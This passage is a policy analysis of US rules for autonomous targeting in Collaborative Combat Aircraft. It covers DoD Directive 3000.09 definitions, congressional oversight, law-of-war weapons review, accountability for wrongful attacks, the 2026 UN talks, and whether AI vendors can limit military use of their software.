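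Just Security recommends that the Pentagon define how tightly bound a group must be. For air combat, the directive could require cancelling a pilot's approval whenever the track becomes doubtful. Testers could easily check this safeguard.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated, including software that commands other weapons. It argues that the military still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although software elsewhere may combine the sensor data, choose the target and assign a drone to attack it.

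For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the 2023 text requires an operator to select the target, and it defines an operator as a person. If a program on the ground assigned a target to each of eight CCAs, the jets would therefore not be semi-autonomous. A reader could miss this because each jet would attack only its assigned target. The proposed definition would clarify an existing rule for CCAs more than it would create a new one.

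The wider version of the CSIS proposal goes too far. It would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover a program that plans refuelling or filters radar noise. Three senior officials couldn't review all of these carefully. A narrower test would cover only programs whose output determines which target a weapon attacks without a person choosing it.

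CSIS also argues that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy in exercises because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, but earlier in the same paper it says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. The case for experiments in exercises doesn't depend on whether Russia has fielded such systems, because the Air Force needs to know how the software fails before it decides whether to use it.

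### What Congress requires

Congress has so far relied mostly on reporting requirements for the Pentagon. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. If the Pentagon issued the update on the day it was due, the committees should have known by early October. The 2025 act added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which runs until the end of 2029. The 2026 act requires notice of every waiver.

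These duties give members of Congress a chance to object, but they don't stop anything, and the committees don't have to tell the public what they learn. In 2026 a Senate panel went further by approving rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That is an early step, since both chambers have to pass the same text. If such rules became law, the Pentagon could no longer remove them by rewriting its own directive.

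The Pentagon's plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command also depend partly on Congress. The command is supposed to begin work by October 2027 and to have some of the powers of a military service, such as buying equipment. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November told staff to discuss those powers with Congress by the end of the year. The memo adds that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Under the 2023 directive, the new command would need the same senior approvals as everyone else, but it would presumably push for easier approvals because its purpose is to spread autonomous weapons quickly.

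### Reviewing a weapon under the law of war

US forces must follow the law of war whatever the directive requires. The law forbids weapons that can't be aimed at a military target or that cause unnecessary suffering. It also requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

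A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never joined it but reviews weapons under its own policy. The directive requires this review when the military buys or modifies semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a CCA needs a legal review even when it is exempt from senior review.

The legal review is fairly simple for a CCA that attacks only what a pilot selects, because missiles like the AIM-120 have been in service for decades and the pilot can judge each attack. If software selects the targets, lawyers have to assess how often it will be wrong in the places where commanders plan to use it.

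Suppose the software mistakes 1% of airliners for enemy fighters, and each mistake is independent. If one airliner strays into closed airspace during a patrol, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1%. If 60 airliners pass through on a busy route, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 45%. A commander might lawfully use the software in the first area and not in the second, although the code is identical. Lawyers therefore have to approve the software only for certain conditions and trust commanders to stay within them.

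The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automation can reduce civilian harm, because automated identification and tracking can help weapons strike military targets more accurately. This is plausible for software that corrects a tired pilot's mistakes, and the law doesn't require a human decision that makes attacks less accurate. But supporting the claim requires evidence about particular software in particular conditions, and no such evidence is public for a CCA.

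### Who is responsible for a wrongful attack?

If a CCA shot down an airliner because its software labelled the airliner a bomber and the pilot approved the shot, the United States would be responsible for any resulting violation of international law, whether a person or a program made the mistake. Holding an individual criminally responsible would be harder, because war crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. A pilot who reasonably trusted a display that showed no sign of trouble would have none of these.

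Human approval of an attack doesn't guarantee that anyone will be punished for it. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability, and no one was court-martialed.

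Responsibility moves further from the pilot when software selects the target. The commander who approved the area and time limit might be at fault for sending the jets near a busy air route. The officials who approved the software might have ignored bad test results. The doctrine of command responsibility fits poorly because it holds commanders responsible for crimes by subordinates, and software can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal.

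The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI hold its staff responsible for how they develop, deploy and use it. This rule is useful only if investigators can find out who decided what. For each attack, the Air Force would need to keep the sensor data, the software version, the pilot's orders and the limits in force at the time.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court shielded contractors from many claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about. A mission autonomy vendor may find this defence harder to use if the Air Force specified only what the software should achieve and let the vendor decide how. Families of people killed in combat abroad would face other legal obstacles before a court reached that question.

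### The UN talks of November 2026

A treaty could set limits that the Pentagon couldn't rewrite alone. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

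Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states at the conference favoured a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant.

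The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold more talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that the outcome disappointed human rights groups and that Russia's opposition had weakened it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes this to opposition from the United States and Israel. The convention works by consensus, so one country can hold up an agreement.

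The pledge puts no new limit on CCAs for now. Even a binding treaty might not affect CCAs as the Air Force describes them, because the proposed rules are aimed at weapons with little or no human oversight. A treaty would matter much more for the hypothetical update that lets a CCA choose targets within an area. States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines, but that treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

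### Can a vendor limit how the military uses its software?

A company can ask for a clause that bars the military from using its software to select targets, and the government can refuse to buy on those terms. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to change its contract with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to remove safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

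The dispute concerned a general AI model, not CCA software, and none of the six companies in the Air Force's mission autonomy pool was a party to it. But the Pentagon had already ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so lawful use includes them. A vendor that accepts the clause relies on Directive 3000.09 to govern its product, and the Pentagon can change that directive every year or waive its senior reviews.

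In June, NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This clearly rules out a hidden switch that would let a CCA vendor turn off its software during a war. It is less clear whether the memorandum rules out a use limit in the contract, which would give the vendor a right to complain or sue but wouldn't stop the jet from flying.

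The government's position has a strong democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive. A pilot also shouldn't discover in combat that a vendor has withdrawn permission. CSIS makes a related argument when it calls for the government to own the software that coordinates drones.

The argument for vendor limits is that the company may know best where its product fails. If engineers have trained and tested a program only on military aircraft, they have good reason to object to its use near airliners. The directive already gives such objections some force, since it requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. A vendor could therefore get much of what it wants without a veto by documenting what its software has not been tested to do. The Air Force could still run the missing tests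 and approve the new use.

A contractual limit would also be hard to enforce, because the records of combat missions are usually secret and the vendor might never learn that the military had broken it. And A-GRA makes a vendor's refusal less of an obstacle, because if one of the six vendors won't let its software choose targets, the Air Force can ask the other five.
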